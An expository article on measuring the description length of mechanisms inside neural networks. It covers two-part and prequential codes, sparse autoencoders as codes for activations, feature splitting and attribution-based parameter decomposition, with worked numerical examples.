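# Parameter decomposition and the description length of individual mechanisms in neural networks

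## Description length and the mechanisms inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets through many small corrections on examples. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that write a trained network's list as a sum of simpler lists, chosen so that only a few of them matter on any one input. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that networks learn. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) set out the approach on toy networks, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version to a small language model with 67 million parameters.

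Both teams start from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. This makes their methods relevant to arguments about which goals training selects, since some of those arguments appeal to how simple a goal is. It would be useful to know how many bits of a network belong to its goal and how many to what it knows and can do, but that requires a way to assign bits to one part of a network.

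Description length here means the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated code to a stated accuracy. Changing the code or the accuracy changes this number, sometimes by a factor of a thousand.

### Weights, activations and rank

Most networks are made of layers. A layer multiplies a vector (an ordered list of numbers) by a weight matrix (a rectangular table of weights), then applies a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers a layer produces, before or after the nonlinear function, are called activations. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Language models also have attention layers, which move information between positions in a text and also consist largely of weight matrices.

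The simplest kind of matrix, apart from one full of zeros, is a column vector times a row vector. Such a matrix has rank one. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that sum to it. Here is a matrix of rank two:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\2&3&2\\0&3&0\end{pmatrix}
=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A}
+
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&3&0\end{pmatrix}}_{B}
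$$

The row vector in each piece works as a detector. Its product with the input is a single number, which scales the column vector, and the piece adds the result to the output. On the input (1, 0, 0), the detector in A gives 1 and the detector in B gives 0, so the whole output, (1, 2, 0), comes from A, and deleting B would change nothing. On (0, 1, 0), the detector in A gives 0 and the detector in B gives 3, so the whole output, (0, 3, 3), comes from B.

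The split into A and B is only one of many. The same matrix also equals

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1&3&-1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

With these pieces, the input (1, 0, 0) activates both detectors, at 1 and −1, and their contributions partly cancel to give the same output as before. Linear algebra gives no reason to prefer either split. A rule that favours using few pieces on each input would select A and B, because one of the two inputs tried here needs only A and the other needs only B, whereas the alternative split needs both of its pieces for one of the inputs. Parameter decomposition applies this kind of rule to whole networks.

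A low-rank matrix also takes fewer numbers to describe. A matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns has a million entries, but if its rank is one, two thousand numbers are enough to specify it.

### Bits for the model and bits for the data

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the minimum description length principle to Jorma Rissanen, in 1978, and gives its best-known form, the two-part code. To describe data $D$ with the help of a model $M$, one first writes down the model and then writes down whatever the model leaves unsettled:

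$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

The principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. The last term is calculated in a standard way. If a model gives an event probability $p$, a good code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to report that the event happened, which is one bit for an even chance and ten bits for a chance of 1 in 1,024. The message is therefore shorter when the model gave a higher probability to what happened.

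A bent coin is tossed 1,000 times and comes up heads 900 times. Without a model, recording the tosses takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits. If the sender first states that the probability of heads is 90 percent, the tosses take only about 0.47 bits each. Stating a whole percentage takes about 7 bits, so the total is about 476. Stating the probability to six decimal places would take 20 bits and save less than one bit on the tosses, so the extra digits would make the total longer. The best precision for a model depends on how much data it describes.

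### The price of a whole network

The idea of penalizing a network for its weights in this way goes back to 1993, when Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagined a sender and a receiver. Both can see the inputs, but only the sender can see the correct outputs, which it must communicate to the receiver. The sender trains a network of an agreed shape, sends its weights, and then sends the network's error on each training case. The receiver runs the network on the inputs and adds the errors to the results to recover the correct outputs exactly.

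Hinton and van Camp set the precision of each weight by making it noisy, so that it has a small bell curve of possible values instead of one exact value. To transmit such a weight, the sender uses some random bits to pick a value from the curve and sends that value in full. Once the receiver has all the outputs, it can rerun the training, reconstruct the curve and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the receiver recovers those bits as well as the weight, they are subtracted from the weight's description length. The remaining length measures how far the weight's curve differs from a curve that the two parties agreed on beforehand (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A very noisy weight takes few bits to describe, and each halving of the noise adds about one bit. But noisy weights make noisy predictions, so the errors take more bits to describe. Training looks for the best trade-off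 between the two.

Hinton and van Camp tested the scheme by predicting how effective certain peptide molecules are, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. Trained with no penalty on describing its weights, the network had a relative error of 0.967 on new molecules, where guessing the average scores 1. With the penalty, the error fell to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 from the best ordinary method of keeping weights small. However, the solution with the shortest total description was a network that ignored its input and always predicted the average. To avoid it, they had to start the penalty at a twentieth of its proper value and raise it in steps. Under their code, a network that worked saved fewer bits on the 105 cases than describing its weights required. They left open whether the problem lay in the principle or in their way of describing the weights.

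A cruder way to save bits is to round the weights. Allowing each weight only $n$ different values costs $\log_2 n$ bits per weight, so sixteen values cost four bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) goes one step further, compressing the rounded weights as one would compress any file and taking the size of the result as the description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, asked how much rounding a network can stand. They worked with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, and looked for the smallest $n$ at which the loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) rose by no more than 0.5. Their theory predicts roughly

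$$\text{bits per weight} \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated rise in loss and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures how fast the stock of nearly-as-good weight settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Over a large stretch of training the smallest workable $n$ rose in a straight line with their estimates of $\lambda$. On this formula every halving of the tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the network as a whole. It makes little sense, then, to speak of the number of bits in a network without saying how much error one will accept.

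Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several codes for sending the correct labels of two standard image collections to someone who already has the images. The collections were MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The lengths below are in thousands of bits and include the bits needed for the model.

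| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model, all ten labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part code, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code (noisy weights) | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 45.3 |

Writing out the weights in full takes far more bits than the labels the network is supposed to help encode, and practical compression schemes do not shrink the weights enough to change that. The variational code, a descendant of Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights, does beat having no model. The prequential code is shorter still, by a factor of about two on CIFAR10 and more than five on MNIST. The running text of the paper gives the variational figure for MNIST as 24.1, which makes the gap a little wider. The two-part figures rest on other researchers' published results, and they are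 lower bounds because they count only the weights, not the labels. For the variational and prequential codes, Blier and Ollivier chose whichever of their own networks gave the shortest length, so the networks behind those two rows differ. The variational code did best with small networks, and its best network for CIFAR10 classified only about two thirds of new photographs correctly, against 93 percent for the prequential one.

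The prequential code achieves short description lengths by never sending the weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure, including the random seed. The sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed. Both sides train on that batch and arrive at identical weights, which they use to encode and decode the next batch in fewer bits. They then train again on all the data so far and repeat the process for each remaining batch. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can also produce the trained network.

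Some of those bits describe the network itself. To estimate how many, Blier and Ollivier subtract the bits that would have been needed to send the labels if the receiver had held the final network from the start. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area between the learning curve and the final loss. By this measure, a network that learns its task from few examples is simple, however many weights it has. The subtraction was justified only by intuition for some years, until Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a result about it in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They showed that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the difference is on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, given a code suited to the training procedure. This bound can be loose. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*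 (2026) compares the prequential estimate with one from a newer code that describes the trained network explicitly. The prequential estimate is usually larger, though the two mostly rank datasets alike.

All of these methods give a description length for the whole network, but none gives one for an individual mechanism inside it. The prequential code uses every bit to encode labels, and as Yang and colleagues point out, the information about the weights has no separate section, so one could not pick out the bits from which the network learned to recognise a seven. Hinton and van Camp's code does assign a length to each weight, but a single weight is rarely a meaningful unit. A skill may depend on thousands of weights, each of which may also serve many other skills, so adding up the lengths of the weights behind each skill would count the same bits several times.

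### Mechanisms, ablation and superposition

A better unit would be a mechanism, which is a part of the network's learned computation that can be used on some inputs and not on others. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread over several layers, but they argue that a single vector could represent them. This vector would have one entry for every weight in the network, with most entries at or near zero. A decomposition consists of such vectors, called parameter components, which sum to the network's weights.

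Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms, or does not use them all equally, on every input. They note that otherwise there would be no separable parts to find. They also concede in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models. Weights can go unused in at least two ways. The activations may have no component in the directions the weights detect, as happened to piece B on the input (1, 0, 0), or a ReLU may set the result to zero, so that nothing later in the network depends on it.

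Ablation tests whether the network uses a part by removing it, wholly or partly, and seeing whether the output changes. Partial removal multiplies the part by a number between 0 and 1. If a component holds the fact about the sky, removing it should damage the network's answers to questions about the colour of the sky but not its arithmetic.

Mechanisms would be easy to find if each had its own neurons (the units in a layer, each holding one activation). But a network can store or compute more features than a layer has dimensions or neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has only two activations, so its state is a point on a plane, and the network has to keep track of three features. It can represent them as three arrows 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its detector reads 1 and the other two read −½.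 A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only the correct one. When two features are present at strength 1, each of their detectors reads ½ instead of 1, and the scheme starts to fail. It works as long as the features rarely occur together.

The unwanted readings are called interference. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many arrows that are almost at right angles to one another, and each unwanted reading is then much smaller than ½ but seldom exactly zero. Because so many arrows fit, a weight matrix may contain more mechanisms than it has rows or columns, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues let their method use more rank-one pieces than the matrix's rank requires. Interference also makes "unused" a matter of degree, since a mechanism that is irrelevant to the current input may still change the output slightly.

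### Dictionary cost and per-input cost

Once someone has found a network's mechanisms, they can measure two different description lengths for each one, which are easy to confuse.

Telegraph-era trading firms kept codebooks of stock phrases, so that a short code could stand for a whole sentence. Suppose a firm has a book of 1,024 phrases, each 50 characters long. At 8 bits a character, each phrase takes 400 bits and the whole book takes 409,600. The firm sends its agent a copy once, and after that it can name any phrase in 10 bits, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Each phrase also has a blank for a quantity from 0 to 15, which takes 4 bits. A message of three phrases then takes 42 bits, compared with 1,212 if the phrases were spelled out and the quantities still took 4 bits each. This saves 1,170 bits a message, so by the 351st message the firm has saved more bits than it used to send the book.

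In a decomposed network, the components correspond to the phrases in the book, and each input corresponds to a message. The bits needed to write down this dictionary of components are counted once, like the bits for the book. Given the dictionary, each input needs additional bits, like the 42 bits for the message, to specify which components are used and how strongly.

A phrase takes up 400 bits in the book, 14 bits in each message that uses it and none in the others. A firm that watched only its telegraph bill would keep adding phrases, because doubling the book adds only one bit to each mention of a phrase. Eventually, every message the firm ever sends could have its own entry. The telegrams would be as short as possible, but the book would be enormous, and a reader couldn't learn from its entries how the messages are put together.

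Versions of the per-input bit count are nearly as old as the idea of counting the bits needed to describe weights. In *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton (1993) included the bits needed to send the network's code for each input (the "code-cost") as one of three terms in the total. Braun and colleagues use the same kind of sum for components. With $C$ rank-one components, each component in use takes $\log_2 C + \alpha$ bits to describe, where $\log_2 C$ bits identify the component and $\alpha$ bits state its strength. With 4,096 components, 8 bits for a strength and 20 components in use, an input requires 400 bits. Listing a strength for every component, used or not, would require 32,768. Their sum does not include the bits needed to describe the 4,096 components themselves.

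The length of the messages and the length of the codebook need not change in the same direction. If every telegram from the firm opened with the same phrase, the firm and its agent could agree to leave it out. The phrase would then add nothing to any message but would still take up 400 bits of the codebook. A component that fixed a network's goal might well be in the same position, if the network pursues the same goal on every input.

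## Sparse autoencoders read as codes for activations

Researchers applied the codebook idea to a network's activations before anyone split its weights into components. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that represent each activation vector as a short list of entries from a large dictionary.

### From an activation to a short list

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form:

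$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 language model. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ contains one detector for each dictionary entry, and there are usually many more entries than numbers in $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the detectors' outputs to zero. It may be a ReLU or TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest outputs. The nonzero outputs are the strengths of the active features. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets.

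For example, in the layer with three arrows on a plane, if the activation is the first arrow at strength 1, only one reading is above zero after the ReLU, so the decoder returns the first arrow. The autoencoder has encoded the activation's two coordinates as a list with one item.

Training adjusts both matrices to make the reconstruction error small while keeping the list short:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

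The penalty $S$ grows with the strengths of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. TopK needs no penalty because $k$ already limits how many features can be active. The usual measure of sparsity is $L_0$, the average number of active features per input.

Optimizing only for sparsity favours a wider dictionary. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The nine-feature dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles share a colour. If the dictionary can keep growing, every activation ends up with its own entry, like the codebook with an entry for every message.

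### Counting the bits in the list

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to judge these dictionaries by description length instead. A sender transmits the decoder once, like the codebook, and then a list of active features and their strengths for each activation, from which a receiver can recover the activation to within an agreed error. An upper bound on the length of one list has the same form as the sum that Braun and colleagues use for components:

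$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $DL$ is the number of bits per activation, $L_0$ is the number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits for each strength, and $D$ is the width of the dictionary, so that $\log_2 D$ bits name one feature. Widening the dictionary usually lowers $L_0$ but makes each name longer, so the shortest list may lie somewhere between the extremes.

They applied the formula to a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, using 7 bits per strength, and compared the autoencoder with a narrow, dense code and a very wide, sparse one.

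| Code | Width $D$ | Active features $L_0$ | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible text | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 1 | 2,006 |

The raw activations need no names, because the sender transmits all 768 numbers in order. For the sparse autoencoder, each name takes 14.6 bits and each strength takes 7, so 65 pairs take about 1,405 bits. The last row is for a hypothetical code with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads), from a vocabulary of 50,257. Naming an entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits, and its strength takes 7 more. Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 for this row. When a reader queried the figure under the blog version of *Interpretability as Compression*, an author replied that they had multiplied the 1,999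 bits by 7. The formula adds the 7, which gives 2,006 bits, still more than the sparse autoencoder's 1,405.

The comparison is uneven, as they acknowledge, because the sparse autoencoder captures only 93 percent of the variance in the activations while the other two codes are exact. The very wide dictionary also needs so many bits only because it covers every possible text. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens. A dictionary that memorised the activations for those tokens would need about 28 bits to specify any one of them, a fiftieth of what the sparse autoencoder needs. It would be useless on new text, and almost every entry would be used for only one token. At 8 bits a number, each entry takes 6,144 bits, so the memorised dictionary would be longer than the raw activations.

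Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the bits needed to send the dictionary out of their calculations, because the sender can spread them over any amount of data. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed width. Their example has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, which take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, or about half a bit per token over 300 million tokens. But if the dictionary grows in proportion to the data, the bits per token don't shrink, and leaving them out removes the penalty that rules out memorising the data.

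This calculation for a single sparse autoencoder is their only comparison for a language model. Leask and colleagues trained a series of eight sparse autoencoders on GPT-2. The last column below shows the results of the same formula for five of them, again with 7 bits per strength.

| Width $D$ | Active features $L_0$ | Squared error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
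| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

Wider dictionaries give longer lists but also better reconstructions, so the table doesn't show which width is best. Finding the best width would require comparing dictionaries of different widths with the same reconstruction error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran such a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the images themselves in place of a network's activations. They trained sparse autoencoders of many widths and sparsities, and compared the ones whose mean squared error on new images was about 0.0150. They then rounded the strengths as coarsely as they could without changing the error much, to about 5 bits each, and calculated the description length from how often each rounded value occurred.

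Narrow dictionaries with many active features gave long descriptions because each active feature added a strength to send. Their features were small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries with few active features also gave long descriptions, because it took many bits to specify which features were active. Their features looked like whole digits from the training set. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Ayonrinde and colleagues call a sparse autoencoder chosen this way an MDL-SAE, after minimum description length. The result is encouraging, but strokes are easy to judge by eye, and images of digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

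### When the bits of separate features add up

A short code need not be a readable one. A decoder with several nonlinear layers could probably compress activations further, but the meaning of each number in its code would depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity. If $e$ is an explanation and the $z_i$ are the active features with their strengths, they require

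$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i),$$

so that someone who understands each feature separately also understands them together. A decoder that only adds up directions satisfies this, because each feature contributes the same direction to the reconstruction whatever else is active.

They go on to say that the description lengths must add up as well. Each feature then has its own length, which is the entropy of its strength:

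$$DL(z_i) = H(p_i) = -\sum_{z} p_i(z)\log_2 p_i(z),$$

where $p_i(z)$ is the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ has strength $z$, counting zero as a strength. This is the average number of bits that the best code for that feature would use. If the sums were exact, they would answer, for activations, the question of how many bits belong to one part.

However, the sum of the entropies equals the length of the best code for the whole list only if the features are statistically independent, and is larger otherwise. A linear decoder does not make features independent, since two features can contribute separate directions and still tend to occur together.

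With numbers added, Ayonrinde and colleagues' example of a bird and an animal shows why it is hard to assign a description length to each feature. Suppose 20 percent of inputs mention an animal and 5 percent mention a bird. Reporting "animal" takes 0.722 bits per input on average and reporting "bird" takes 0.286, for a total of 1.008. But every bird is an animal, so the sender can report "animal" first and report whether it is a bird only when there is an animal. The second report then averages 0.162 bits, and the total falls to 0.884. The sender could also report "bird" first, using 0.286 bits, and then report "animal" only when there is no bird, using 0.598. The total is still 0.884, but "bird" now takes 0.286 bits instead of 0.162. Some of the bits belong to both features, and the code doesn't determine how to divide them.

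Their remedy is to arrange such features in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, and to treat each tree as one thing to understand. The bits then add up across trees if the trees are independent. Within a tree, the number of bits for each feature still depends on the order in which the features are encoded.

Dependence between concepts also affects which features the shortest code selects. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) measures the length of a code by its number of active features and assumes a known set of orthogonal concepts. If two concepts nearly always occur together, a code can represent both with one active feature that mixes them instead of two separate ones. The paper proves, under further simplifying assumptions, that whenever the most accurate dictionary at a given sparsity mixes concepts,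 any unmixed dictionary that is at least as accurate must use more active features. Shortening the code can therefore make its features harder to understand separately, particularly where concepts often occur together.

### Feature splitting

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, that became three features for different kinds of base64 text. Some splits are useful because they add a distinction that the small dictionary missed, but others add nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention the example of a dictionary with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

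An example with two features, A and B, that are each either on or off shows when description length discourages a split. A dictionary can keep these two features or split them into three that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The split always lowers $L_0$, because inputs with both A and B now activate one feature instead of two, but it does not always save bits. If A and B are independent and each is on for 10 percent of inputs, the two original features take 0.938 bits and the three split ones take 0.954, so description length favors keeping the original two. If half the inputs with A also have B, the split features take only 0.859 bits, and description length favors the split.

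The coloured shapes are a harder test. If all nine combinations are equally common, each of the six colour and shape features is on for a third of inputs, and their entropies sum to 5.51 bits. Each of the nine combined features is on for a ninth of inputs, and their entropies sum to 4.53 bits. Description length, counted feature by feature, therefore favours the combined features, as sparsity does. This is because the colours exclude one another, so a code that represents each colour separately wastes bits recording that a blue square is neither red nor green.

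Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary only delays the point at which the nine-feature dictionary gives the shorter total description. Its three extra directions of 768 numbers take 18,432 bits, which its shorter codes save after about 19,000 inputs. A code that took account of the exclusions would need $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, per input with either dictionary, so the smaller dictionary would give the shorter total description however much data there was. Description length therefore discourages some needless splits, but adding up the features' separate lengths, as independent additivity requires, weakens the penalty whenever the features exclude one another.

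### Two lists for one activation

Even with the dictionary fixed, an activation may have more than one equally good list. Suppose the dictionary contains directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and also a third direction $f_3 = f_2 - 3f_1$. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 = 4f_1 + f_3.$$

One list has $f_1$ and $f_2$, each at strength 1. The other has $f_1$ at strength 4 and $f_3$ at strength 1. Both give the same reconstruction with two active features, so we can't use accuracy or sparsity to choose between them. If $f_2$ and $f_3$ have different labels, the activation has two different explanations. The encoder outputs only one of the lists, but a different encoder for the same dictionary might output the other.

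A proposed repair is to choose the list with the shorter description. The simple formula gives $2(B + \log_2 D)$ for both lists, so it cannot choose between them. The entropy version can, because it gives common strengths shorter codes than rare ones. Suppose that when $f_1$ is active, it has strength 1 half the time and strength 4 one-sixteenth of the time. Those strengths then take 1 bit and 4 bits. If $f_2$ and $f_3$ otherwise take the same number of bits, the first list is 3 bits shorter.

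This usually breaks the tie, but the frequencies come from lists that some encoder has already produced, so another encoder could give different code lengths. An encoder's list can also be noticeably worse than the best one. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, made synthetic activations from a known dictionary and trained TopK autoencoders on them. When they kept one trained dictionary fixed and worked out the best strengths for each activation separately, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

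### Different runs, different dictionaries

The 2024 account also raises the question of whether training would find the same dictionary twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its detector and its direction both closely matched those of a single feature in the other run. The runs shared 42 percent of features for a dictionary of about 32,000 on a language model with 160 million parameters, and 30 percent for a dictionary of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Agreement was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more features active at once.

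Later work found more agreement, partly because it compared only the directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features of which 64 were active. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. About 52 percent of features reappeared in nearly every run and 10 percent in almost none. Longer training reduced the second group, but it levelled off at about 8 percent. In an older type of autoencoder, with a ReLU and a penalty on the strengths, 81 percent of features recurred in nearly every run at a similar sparsity. But it captured 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK.

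The number of active features can strongly affect how many features recur across runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), 64 percent of features recurred across three runs on a small model when 64 features were active, but only 3 percent recurred when 256 were active. With 256 active, most of the dictionary was almost unused, but even among the features in regular use, only about 16 percent recurred.

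Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. The directions of these features varied from run to run, but they spanned much the same space each time. The autoencoders seemed to use different axes for the same space, much as the rank-two matrix could be split into rank-one pieces in more than one way. In a synthetic test that supported this reading, twenty of the true features lay in a single plane, and training recovered the plane but not the individual features.

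Dictionary size causes a similar ambiguity. Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others repeated or combined what it already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The second autoencoder captured only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are approximate. Still, they concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

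Better training may remove some of the variation between runs. On Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, the average similarity between TopK's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 features to 0.18 with about 12,000. Their method drops the encoder and solves for each activation's list during training, and it recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in all sixteen settings they tried. On real vision and language models, it made dictionaries 17.6 percent more consistent between runs than the average of six existing methods. Real activations have no known dictionary to check against, so this gain in consistency is only indirect evidence that the features are the right ones.

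Another response is to stop treating a single direction as the unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group directions into blocks that switch on together, and count the bits with a fuller formula than the one from 2024:

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The first term encodes which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active, and the second encodes the strengths inside them. The third encodes the residual $r$, the part the blocks fail to reconstruct, up to the tolerated error $\delta$. The last is the description length of the dictionary, here written $D$, spread over $N$ tokens. Grouping directions into blocks greatly reduces the bits needed to specify which are active. Picking 8 blocks of three directions from 4,096 takes 81 bits, whereas picking 24 single directions from the same 12,288 takes 247. On DINOv3, a vision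 model, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity tested. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, so this code gives a meaningful length for the block but not for each direction in it.

### Reporting a feature and computing it

Even a perfectly stable dictionary would not give the description length of a mechanism. Suppose two features are each active on 1 percent of tokens, always at the same strength. Each takes about 0.08 bits per token to report, and each takes up one direction of 768 numbers in the dictionary. One might mark a comma, which the network can read almost directly from its input. The other might mark a mistake in a proof, which could depend on weights spread over many layers. Both have the same length in the code because it describes the activations and leaves out the weights that compute them.

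A feature that is on at the same strength for every input takes no bits to report, because the decoder can absorb it into the constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. This is true however many weights the network uses to produce the feature.

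## Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Measuring the computation behind a feature requires splitting up the weights that perform it. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues published a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). An attribution is an estimate of how much a part of the network contributes to its output.

### Mechanisms as lists of weights

A network's weights contain everything it learns, so Braun and colleagues look for its mechanisms there. Their vectors can describe parts of any size, from nothing (the zero vector) to the whole network (the full vector of weights).

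A single part can act on several dimensions together. Lee Sharkey, one of the method's authors, gave an example in the podcast interview *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025). Some networks store the days of the week in order around a circle. A dictionary of directions needs seven entries for them, but the circle lies in a plane, and an operation such as moving on by one day could be a single rotation of that plane, which is a rank-two matrix.

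Braun and colleagues make three demands of a decomposition. The components must sum to the network's weights,

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the full vector of weights and $P_1,\dots,P_C$ are the components. They call this faithfulness. Minimality means that as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. Simplicity means that each component uses as little machinery as possible, which they measure by the ranks of its matrices, added up over the layers.

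Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are all necessary. The whole network, taken as one component, is faithful and minimal but not simple, so it explains nothing. Splitting the network into separate weights gives simple components with the right sum, but almost all of them are needed on every input. Without faithfulness, one could keep adding components that imitate the network on ever narrower sets of inputs, much as a sparse autoencoder can keep splitting its features. Braun and colleagues consider a layer that applies one linear map to every input. A dictionary method can describe this map with more and more special cases, each active on fewer inputs. They argue that APD would do best with a single component, because with extra components the sum would no longer match the network's weights.

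### The bits for one input

The simplest case is a network whose components all have rank one. Each component in use then takes $\log_2 C$ bits for its name and $\alpha$ bits for its strength, as in the sum from the first section. To extend this to higher ranks, Braun and colleagues treat a component of rank two as two rank-one pieces that are always active together. The pieces can share a name, but each still has its own strength. The length for an input $x$ is therefore

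$$L_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0 \Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big).$$

Here $A_c(x)$ is the attribution of component $c$, and $\lVert A_c(x)\rVert_0$ is 1 if the component influences the output and 0 otherwise. $P_{c,l}$ is the component's matrix in layer $l$. The total length of the names is $\log_2 C$ times the number of active components, which corresponds to the minimality requirement. The total length of the strengths is $\alpha$ times the total rank of those components, which corresponds to the simplicity requirement.

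Like the sum for rank-one components, this counts only the description length for each input and leaves out the dictionary. A rank-one piece of a 1000-by-1000 matrix therefore has the same length as one of a 10-by-10 matrix, although it takes a hundred times as many numbers to write down.

When the description length of a sparse autoencoder left out the dictionary, the dictionary could grow until every activation had its own entry. In APD the components must sum to the weights, and Braun and colleagues think that there cannot be more components than weights. This limits the size of the dictionary of components but does not count the bits needed to describe it.

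Filan asked Sharkey why the method minimises the number of components per input instead of the total. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, the formula gives the same length as if both had used 1, 3 and 5. Sharkey replied that the method also aims for a small total, and that training should favour it when inputs can share components. Filan took this to mean that components fitted to the same part of the network would merge, which assumes that the network has definite parts. Sharkey was undecided about that, since the best explanation may be just the shortest one, even for a hand-designed network.

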